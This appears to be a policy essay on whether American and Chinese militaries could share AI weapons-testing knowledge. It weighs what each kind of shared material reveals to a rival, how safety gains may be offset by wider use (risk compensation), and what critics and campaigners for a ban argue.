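A permissive action link for a drone would be fairly easy to build, since engineers can require a code before the warhead arms. But the lock would prevent only unauthorised use. It would not stop an authorised drone from mistaking a bus for a tank, nor would it have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew had authority to fire. Engineers need a lot of data, tests and experience to make a weapon recognise its targets reliably, and they can't pass these on in a speech.

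Ding's distinction can still help to sort what two militaries might exchange. The table puts the easiest items first.

| Item | What the rival needs in order to use it | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Agreed definitions | Almost nothing |
| Lost-link conventions for peacetime | Its own programmers | Behaviour that it could largely observe anyway |
| General test methods | Some discussion between engineers | Little, unless they show which threats worry the testers |
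| Incident reports | A common format | That something went wrong, and possibly why |
| Test data | Matching sensors and labels | What the sensors see and which conditions testers have covered |
| Failure results | Detailed knowledge of the system | Where to attack it |
| Model internals | The software, and often the people who built it | Nearly everything |

Vocabulary, peacetime lost-link conventions and general test methods resemble the early locks because each side can apply the ideas with its own people, without installing anything from the other. A lost-link rule can fit in one sentence. Much of the material on testing is already public in both countries, so a meeting would mainly let engineers ask why the other side prefers one method to another.

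Sharing a model's internals, by contrast, could help a rival evade the system. A rival with a copy of the drone's network could try millions of paint patterns on its own computers until it found one that hid a tank. The network might also do little to help the rival make its own systems safer, because it was trained for a particular camera.

Rivals could share some test data and keep the rest secret. Pictures of enemy tanks would show how well an army's sensors work, but pictures of buses, ambulances and fishing boats are not secret. Two militaries could assemble a joint collection of pictures of things that nobody should attack, taken in snow, fog and poor light. Each could use it to test its own weapons at home. To guard against doctored images, they could use the collection only for testing, not training. A cheating rival could still leave out the hard cases, so neither side should treat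 a good score as proof that a weapon is safe.

Bucknall and colleagues reach similar conclusions about AI safety research, most of it civilian. They consider four risks:

- joint work could make AI more capable everywhere
- it could help a rival catch up or pull ahead
- it could expose secrets
- it could give someone a chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor.

One comparison of four research areas found two better suited to cooperation. The first is writing shared procedures and best practices, which mostly sets down what both sides already know. The second is research on ways to verify claims about an AI system. Shared computing infrastructure and joint evaluation of models looked harder. In a joint evaluation, for example, a rival could copy any special techniques the evaluator has for getting the best performance out of a model, and use them to improve its own.

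These are the researchers' judgements rather than measurements, and they did not assess weapons. Verification in particular may be harder for an army. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre without learning what they compute, but would find it difficult to check how a drone selects targets without learning how to deceive it. The researchers also call existing methods for proving that complex AI systems meet a specification "severely underdeveloped".

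### Why failure reports are dangerous to share

A failure report is probably the most useful thing one weapons tester can give another. It is also one of the most dangerous, because the information that helps an engineer prevent a failure can also help an enemy cause one.

Suppose a drone normally misses 5 per cent of the tanks it flies over, but misses 40 per cent when the sun is low behind them. If one flight in 20 is in low sun, the drone still misses only about 7 per cent overall. An engineer in another country who reads a report of the flaw can check whether low sun also confuses their own drones, which might otherwise mistake a bus for a tank and attack it. But an enemy commander who reads the same report will move tanks when the sun is low, and the drone will then miss 40 per cent of them.

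If an enemy learns the code to a nuclear lock, the owner can change the code, and a description of how the lock works remains fairly harmless. A neural network has no such code, so its owner has to retrain and retest it to remove a weakness that an enemy has learned about. Networks trained on similar images also tend to make similar mistakes, so a report about one drone may expose a weakness in the same army's other drones, and possibly in the rival's.

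An army could fix the flaw before sharing the report. Security researchers often give makers of commercial software around 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. An army that has 5,000 drones and can update 500 a week would need ten weeks to update them all after the new software passes its tests. Drones stored in remote depots could take much longer, and an enemy who knew about the flaw could look for drones that still had it.

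The army could also leave out the technical details. After an accident, it could tell the rival that an uncrewed boat had fired because its software misread a radar signal, without saying which signal. This might stop the rival from retaliating, but it would help the rival's engineers little. Governments would therefore do better to separate messages meant to calm a crisis from reports meant to prevent the next accident.

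Bucknall and colleagues recommend a common definition of an AI incident and clear rules on what to report and to whom. RAND thinks the United States could learn from China about reporting schemes, because all three AI regulations China had at the time of RAND's analysis required some form of incident reporting. These rules cover civilian AI, but officials could apply their experience of which questions get useful answers to military AI.

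A rival also has to believe what it hears. An army might claim a weakness it does not have, hoping its enemy will rely on it in a war, and the enemy may doubt even an honest account. Podvig notes that the Soviet Union never tried to explain to the United States how its launch procedures guarded against a hasty decision. He doubts an explanation would have worked, because Americans were very sceptical when Soviet leaders promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first.

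### Official and unofficial talks

The American and Chinese governments held their first dedicated talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but issued no joint statement. Biden and Xi's statement on nuclear launch decisions followed that November. The dialogue announced in September 2026 is more ambitious, but the plans officials have publicly described concern commercial models. There is no public sign that the two governments have exchanged methods for testing AI weapons.

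People outside government have discussed military AI for longer, in what diplomats call Track II talks. The Brookings Institution in Washington and a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing began a dialogue on AI and national security in 2019. Participants discussed which targets should be off limits to AI weapons and how people should supervise those weapons, and worked on a glossary of AI terms. In 2021 the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva, published a draft code of conduct for military AI that drew on discussions among American, Chinese and other experts. Neither the American nor the Chinese government adopted the code. So far the talks have mostly produced shared vocabulary and draft principles, which are the easiest things to exchange.

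Nuclear specialists have kept up more technical contacts. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford programme with Chinese nuclear experts that ran from 2014 to 2020 and dealt partly with nuclear terrorism. The programme built on long relationships between scientists in the two countries, which suggests that some of these relationships survived the end of the laboratory exchange in 1999.

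In July 2026, American and Chinese experts met for two days at a nuclear security centre outside Beijing that their governments had opened together ten years earlier. According to NTI (2026), an American non-profit organisation that helped run the meeting, strategic competition had "derailed official engagement on nuclear security". The experts discussed using AI to detect intruders and manage data at nuclear sites, and identified areas where their governments could cooperate. The meeting shows that experts can still talk when official relations are bad. But experts on guarding nuclear material can't explain how a navy tests its drones, so the meeting does little to build the contacts needed for cooperation on military AI.

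Civilian researchers have many more contacts. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese scientists write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers. But most American safety papers have no foreign co-author, and universities discourage work with partners who have military links, so these contacts are weakest among the people who test weapons.

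Such talks may be less politically risky than officials fear. NTI and another organisation commissioned a poll in which 85 per cent of registered American voters supported working with China to reduce AI risks. But both organisations favour engagement, and people who support the general idea might still object to Pentagon engineers advising the PLA.

### Whether talks leak useful knowledge

RAND makes a strong case for caution, because some safety methods directly make AI more useful. For example, developers use human ratings to train a model to behave well, but the same technique can train it to promote Communist Party ideology. A test of how well a model can hack computers can also be used to train models to hack better. Even research on how neural networks work internally has occasionally helped engineers design more efficient ones, which are particularly valuable to Chinese companies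 that can't buy the best American chips.

Conversations about military AI can leak information even if nobody hands over a document. If an American tester asks three questions about thermal decoys, the Chinese delegation may conclude that American drones have trouble with them. Refusing to discuss a topic can also reveal information. The less experienced side also tends to learn more. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that China was a latecomer to nuclear science and "eager to learn" when cooperation began, while the United States was ahead in everything. Safety knowledge could also make a rival's weapons more effective, even if nobody revealed a secret.

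A common reply is that Chinese researchers are good enough to discover most of these things themselves. RAND accepts that this is partly true but answers that a lead of a few months could still matter, especially if progress speeds up. That is a good reason to protect a new technique, but not to avoid discussing definitions or published test methods, which give the United States no lead.

Governments can also limit leaks. In the laboratory exchange of the 1990s, committees on each side approved topics in advance. The Americans checked the backgrounds of Chinese visitors, restricted where they could go, and briefed their own scientists on how to answer sensitive questions. Such precautions can't guarantee that nothing leaks, and the exchange still drew accusations of espionage. Anyone who organises talks on military AI should expect similar accusations and keep good records of what people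 said.

RAND advises avoiding technical matters for now and discussing subjects like incident reporting and risk management. It hopes this will also build the relationships needed for closer cooperation later. Ding's cases give some reason to doubt that, because the relationships that helped with Russia came from years of joint work between scientists. Talks on risk management may lead officials to trust each other, but they won't build relationships between the two sides' weapons testers.

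Those testers could start with peacetime lost-link conventions, which are technical enough to need engineers. If the meetings went well, the same people could later compare methods for testing in snow or formats for accident reports. Even then, they should probably keep detailed failure results to themselves, because their countries might still go to war.

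## Whether safety practices make AI weapons more effective

If American and Chinese testers learned from each other, both countries' weapons could fail less often and hit their targets more often. Critics worry that a rival with well-tested weapons would fight better. They also worry that an army that trusts its weapons may use them so much more that it has as many accidents as before, and that promises of responsible use may persuade people to accept weapons they would otherwise have questioned.

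### Reliability as fighting power

When Imbrie and Kania proposed cooperation in 2019, they acknowledged that making machine learning more reliable could let rivals field AI weapons "more quickly and effectively". They wrote that any collaboration would have to balance the benefits against the drawbacks, but did not say whether faster, more effective deployment would outweigh the reduction in accidents.

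Whether safety work makes a weapon more effective depends largely on which failures it removes. Suppose an army sends 100 loitering drones after tanks. Sixty hit a tank, 35 fail harmlessly, for instance by crashing in a field, and five hit something else. Better batteries and navigation might turn 30 of the harmless failures into hits. The army would then destroy 90 tanks instead of 60, as if it had bought 50 per cent more drones, but would still hit five wrong targets. If engineers instead made the drones break off whenever the software was unsure, four of the five wrong attacks might become harmless failures. The army would destroy no more tanks than before, and probably fewer, since some drones would break off from real tanks.

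A drone becomes more reliable when it gets better at reaching its target or at breaking off an attack. Better image recognition makes drones both more effective and safer, because a drone that can tell a snow-covered bus from a tank is less likely to be wasted on the bus and kill its passengers. A government that wanted to help a rival avoid accidents without helping it win would share ways of making a drone break off an attack, but not ways of getting it to the target.

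Test methods are harder to divide this way. A good winter trial exposes both drones that crash in snow and drones that attack buses. The rival decides which problem to fix first, and during a war it would probably start with the crashes.

### A safer drone on more missions

Now suppose a drone attacks the wrong target once in every 1,000 missions, and the army flies 1,000 missions a year. It should expect one accident a year. Better testing and repairs then cut the rate to one in 4,000. Commanders trust the improved drone and fly 6,000 missions a year, so the expected number of accidents rises:

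6,000 × 1/4,000 = 1.5

| Missions a year | Expected accidents at 1 in 4,000 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.25 |
| 2,000 | 0.5 |
| 4,000 | 1 |
| 6,000 | 1.5 |

If a drone becomes four times safer and an army uses it four times as often, the army will have as many accidents as before. With a smaller increase in use, it will have fewer accidents than before, but still more than if it had not increased its missions.

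People can respond to a safer technology by using it more often or more boldly, and so lose some or all of the gain in safety. Economists call this risk compensation. *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the idea to a 1975 study by Sam Peltzman, who concluded that American drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. The post adds that the evidence for a large effect seems especially strong in NASCAR, the American stock-car series, where drivers compete directly.

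Armies have more reason than motorists to react this way, because they want reliable weapons partly so that commanders will use them on more missions. Americans worried about giving Pakistan better nuclear locks for a similar reason.

The example leaves out two things that make the worry stronger. Commanders who trust a drone may also send it to more difficult places, such as cities or waters near a rival's ships. If the 5,000 extra missions carry twice the usual risk, the expected number of accidents is 2.75 rather than 1.5. Counting accidents also leaves out the harm done by missions that go as planned. If half of all missions destroy their intended target, the army now destroys 3,000 targets a year instead of 500.

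Also, some or all of the extra missions in the example might have happened without the safer drone. Perhaps the army flies 6,000 missions because a war has started. Flying them with the old drone would have led to six accidents instead of 1.5. Only missions flown because the drone is safer count as risk compensation, and an outsider who sees the total rise can't easily tell how many those are.

### The safety–performance model

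In *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) ask whether breakthroughs in AI safety always produce safer AI. The group includes all three researchers behind the race model described earlier. In their new model, each competitor chooses a level of performance and a level of safety. Higher performance relative to the others makes a competitor more likely to win, and greater safety lowers the risk of a disaster that harms everyone. The safer a system has to be, the lower the maximum performance a competitor can reach.

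A safety breakthrough lets competitors either reduce risk at the same performance or increase performance at the same risk. Suppose two rival armies can each field a cautious drone swarm, with a 2 per cent chance of a disaster each year, or a faster swarm with an 8 per cent chance. Both think 8 per cent is too high and field the cautious one. Researchers then find a method that cuts both risks to a quarter, and both armies learn it. The cautious swarm's risk falls to 0.5 per cent, but the faster swarm's risk is now 2 per cent, which the armies were already willing to accept. If each switches to the faster swarm because it expects the other to, the risk is back at 2 per cent and neither army has gained an advantage over the other.

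If the armies were already using the fast swarm and couldn't build anything faster, the method would instead cut the risk from 8 per cent to 2. The modellers call this limit the performance boundary, and a competitor that has reached it can use a breakthrough only to become safer. Small safety improvements are therefore most certain to help when competitors care least about safety, because reckless competitors are the most likely to be at the boundary already. A very large improvement can also make more careful competitors safer, if they reach the boundary before trading all the added safety for performance.

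A breakthrough could even leave the world in more danger than before. In the invented case, this would happen if the method cut the fast swarm's risk only to 3 per cent and both armies still switched. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, by Modeling Cooperation, the team that built the app with Trager, says this can happen in the model only if the improvement works at all levels of performance and one particular formula determines who wins. The team considers both conditions restrictive and the outcome "highly unlikely to apply in practice". It is more concerned about partial or complete compensation, which it expects to be worse where nobody regulates the technology and where much of the harm falls on others. Both are true of rival armed forces.

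Stafford and colleagues reach a less reassuring conclusion about the same problem in their race model. A safety improvement can raise the total risk by tempting a state to deploy a more dangerous version of the technology. Once the technology is safe enough, however, further improvements lower the risk, and states reach this point sooner when their enmity is greater. This is because bitter rivals are already inclined to deploy the dangerous version, so an improvement mostly makes that version safer instead of changing their choice. Although the bitterest rivals are the least likely to share a safety method, they should therefore be the most likely to benefit from sharing it.

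Risk compensation doesn't require a rival. *Notes on risk compensation* works through the decision of a single actor, which could be an army or a company. The actor decides how far to push a technology, *C*, after others have done an amount *S* of safety work. The chance of avoiding disaster is *e*^(−*C*/*S*), where *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718. If there is no disaster, the technology is worth *C* + *k* to the actor, where *k* is how much better it is to do without the technology than to suffer the disaster. The disaster is worth zero. The actor therefore maximises:

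*e*^(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*)

The actor's best choice is *C* = *S* − *k*, as long as that is not negative. If *k* = 1 and *S* = 2, the actor sets *C* at 1 and has a 61 per cent chance of avoiding disaster. If safety work doubles, so that *S* = 4, and the actor leaves *C* at 1, the chance rises to 78 per cent. But its best choice is now *C* = 3, which cuts the chance to 47 per cent. The actor still judges itself better off, because the technology is worth twice as much to it if all goes well. Anyone who shares the disaster but not the benefit is worse off.

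These figures come from one convenient formula, and another could give a smaller effect or none. The post leaves open whether the effect is large for AI. All these models also treat disaster as a single event, such as an accidental nuclear war, but an army can survive many drone accidents and learn from them.

### Whether armies are holding back

A reader of the post pointed out that risk compensation requires what he called "meaningful restraint". A safety improvement can lead people to take more risks only if the danger was holding them back. If armies are already going as fast as they can, the improvement only makes them safer.

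Unreliability does little to deter many armies from using a weapon. In Ukraine, jamming and personnel shortages limit drone use more than fear of accidents does. The US Army sent the Patriot air defense system to war in 2003 with a known problem classifying targets. Supporters of shared safety work can fairly reply that if armies field unreliable weapons anyway, making them more reliable prevents accidents without adding many missions.

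Risk compensation is likely to be strongest for fully autonomous weapons, which worry critics most. The United States has apparently not fielded any for offensive use, and doubts about their reliability are one plausible reason. Anthropic gave poor reliability as its reason for keeping its models out of such weapons. Research that made the models reliable enough would remove that objection.

Unlike other safety work, testing also gives commanders a better idea of how often a weapon fails. Flying a drone 299 times over a range does this without improving the drone. If commanders believed that it hit the wrong target once in 10,000 missions and the trials suggest one in 1,000, they should use it less. The same reader argued that work of this kind can help even where people are holding back, because the actor most likely to press ahead is the one who underestimates the danger. This is a good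 argument for sharing test methods with a rival, provided the tests don't make weapons look safer than they are. Misleading tests would encourage commanders to use the weapons more without preventing any accidents.

### Safety language and military adoption

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that AI companies and some AI safety groups have borrowed the vocabulary of safety engineering and emptied it of meaning. They say this leads armed forces to adopt AI faster and with lower standards.

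Khlaaf and Myers West's main example is the safety case, which in engineering is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined setting. The acceptable level of risk is set first, and the safety case then shows whether the system meets it. They object that Google DeepMind's safety framework also uses the safety case to set that level. They also object to general tests of what an AI model can do, because a high score on puzzles is weak evidence that a model can select targets. Aviation regulators, by comparison, certify a particular aircraft design for particular conditions.

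Khlaaf and Myers West want governments to decide how much risk is acceptable through public debate, as they say the United States did for nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who pioneered the analysis of acceptable risk, proposed an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. A yearly limit also restricts how often a weapon can be used, an advantage that Khlaaf and Myers West don't discuss. If an army may have at most one expected accident a year, and its drones average one accident per 4,000 missions, they can fly at most 4,000 missions a year. A limit per mission would allow any number of flights, so it would do nothing about risk compensation.

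Their paper criticises weak assurance and calls for stricter traditional testing, much as supporters of the proposal do. They also warn that lower standards could put the United States at a disadvantage against China. A Pentagon tester could agree with most of this and still want to discuss test methods with the PLA.

Their evidence that safety language speeds up adoption is less convincing. They describe Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that studied how to evaluate large AI models for defence and ended with the creation of a new office for rapid experimentation. This fits their argument, but the Pentagon might have created the office anyway. They also say that Israel used undertested AI to recommend targets in Gaza, including models that transcribed and translated intercepted Arabic badly. If so, the army used the systems without good assurance, which supports the reply that militaries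 field unreliable weapons anyway. They quote Vice President JD Vance dismissing "hand-wringing about safety", which suggests that at least one leader saw no need to justify moving fast by promising safety.

### What campaigners for a ban argue

Campaigners distrust the idea of responsible military AI for a related reason. Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of more than 270 organisations that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. Its *Will REAIM live up to its…aims?* (2024) noted that the Seoul summit on responsible military AI was also an industry event, with companies that would profit from the technology's spread and an exhibition of the technology. The campaign also asked who would be safer in the "safer tomorrow" promised in the summit's slogan.

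In *On the new demise of ethics*, Elke Schwarz (2025), a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, describes how talk of responsibility can become an argument for buying weapons. Schwarz recalls a panel of experts who seemed to suggest that responsible powers must acquire AI weapons to deter irresponsible ones, and would of course use them responsibly. The US and Chinese governments could both make this argument, since each considers itself the responsible power.

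Schwarz argues in an earlier essay, *The (im)possibility of responsible military AI governance* (2024), that use can also widen regardless of the accident rate, because once a system is common enough, people stop asking whether to use it and start asking how to use it more widely. An army might adopt software to recognise targets it already knows about, then use it to discover new ones. She wants much more attention to when armies should not use AI at all. Testing can't settle that question, because a program that finds people accurately can still be used to find too many of them.

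In June 2026, a coalition including Amnesty International and the digital rights group Access Now called on states and companies to stop using AI in the "kill chain", the process of finding, approving and attacking a target. In the statement, which Access Now published, its members say that "no technical or procedural fixes" can currently prevent the harm this use causes. CADE's *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military* (2026) summarises their argument that human approval becomes a formality if software generates targets faster than people can review them.

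Campaigners support some safety practices. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered at the UN talks in March, welcomed draft measures to help users understand how a weapon works and asked states to make them part of a binding treaty. The coalition objects to voluntary measures that take the place of law. Stop Killer Robots (2026) called the expected result of the February summit "unenforceable guidelines".

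The strongest objection to the campaigners is that the most heavily armed states won't accept a ban. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* urges governments to abandon a "ban or bust" attitude, because the weapons are already causing casualties in Ukraine. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch counters in Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* that the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions created norms that major powers eventually followed, even though some had opposed them. The record is mixed, since the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023. But voluntary measures have not bound the great powers either, and a country can support them alongside a ban.

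### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

Neither Khlaaf and Myers West nor the campaigners document a case from 2025 or 2026 in which an armed force used a weapon more because tests or assurances had shown it to be safe. Such a case would be hard to find, because a researcher would need to know how many missions the force flew before and after it learned the test results, and whether anything else had changed, such as the start of a war. Armed forces rarely publish this information.

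The closest thing to direct evidence is the 2025 experiment with West Point cadets, who relied more on advice when the researchers merely described the adviser as extensively tested. But relying on advice about a picture of an aircraft is very different from ordering more strikes.

American policy in the same two years suggests that governments adopt AI weapons without waiting for assurance that they are safe. The administration asked for far more money for autonomous warfare while cutting back the independent test office. Common Dreams reports that Pete Hegseth oversaw the dismantling of programmes to reduce harm to civilians. A government that expected to win acceptance for its weapons by promising safety would probably have kept the offices that could vouch for them. The White House still demands reliable and controllable AI, so assurance may help it persuade some people, but assurance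 has evidently not been the main reason for the rush to adopt these weapons.

### Measures that enable and measures that restrain

The worry about helping a rival fight applies to some safety practices much more than others. The table ranks the practices by how much they add to fighting power, with the largest contribution first. The ranking is based on judgement rather than measurement, and a badly designed version of any practice could have a different effect.

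| Measure | Fighting power | Accidental escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Raises it most, because the weapon works in snow, among decoys and under jamming | Fewer mistakes, but the weapon can go where nobody can recall it |
| Testing | Raises it if engineers fix what they find | Fewer malfunctions, but little protection against a fight between weapons that work as designed |
| Abort functions | Small effect either way | Lower while the link works |
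| Area limits | Lower, because some targets are out of reach | Lower, if the area excludes the rival's forces |
| Human approval of each attack | Lower where speed matters | Lower, if the person has the time and information to refuse |
| Encounter rules | Little effect in peacetime, but could cost a navy the first shot in a war | Much lower, because the rules also cover weapons that work as designed |

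Abort functions can make commanders more willing to take risks. During the Cold War, the US Air Force could send nuclear bombers towards the Soviet Union on an uncertain warning because the bombers would turn back unless they received a further order. A naval commander who can recall a drone may likewise send it closer to a rival's ships during a crisis. The ability to recall the drone makes each flight safer, but sending it closer creates more chances for an incident.

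Human approval restrains an army only if it slows the army down. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain's plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* mentions a system that could let small army teams make up to 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. One person approving them all would have 3.6 seconds for each. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for limits on speed and scale that keep a system within what its users can take in. Such limits would also stop an army from cancelling out a lower accident rate by making many more attacks.

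That kind of restraint can be a disadvantage in a war. Stafford and colleagues give the example of President Eisenhower, who authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, in case they lost contact with Washington. He did so even though he knew that "something foolish down the chain of command" could start a war by mistake. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* reports that the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, sees a prisoner's dilemma in military AI today, because a less conscientious enemy could exploit any limit a government accepts.

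This is a problem for the idea of cooperation without concessions. If governments agree only to measures that don't weaken them in a war, they will tend to choose robustness and testing, which also strengthen a rival's forces the most. Measures that reliably restrain a weapon usually take away something a commander might want, so they start to look like concessions.

Peacetime is the main exception. An army that isn't fighting loses little by keeping its drones out of an area or at a distance from a rival's ships, and a single unintended attack could start a war that neither side wanted. Fewer such attacks would be valuable even if both sides' weapons also became somewhat better. Governments could reduce the danger of risk compensation by pairing measures that make weapons more reliable with measures that restrict their use. For example, if American and Chinese engineers compare ways of testing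 uncrewed boats, their navies could also agree on how far apart the boats must stay. If better testing then led both navies to send six times as many boats to sea, the extra boats would have to keep their distance too.
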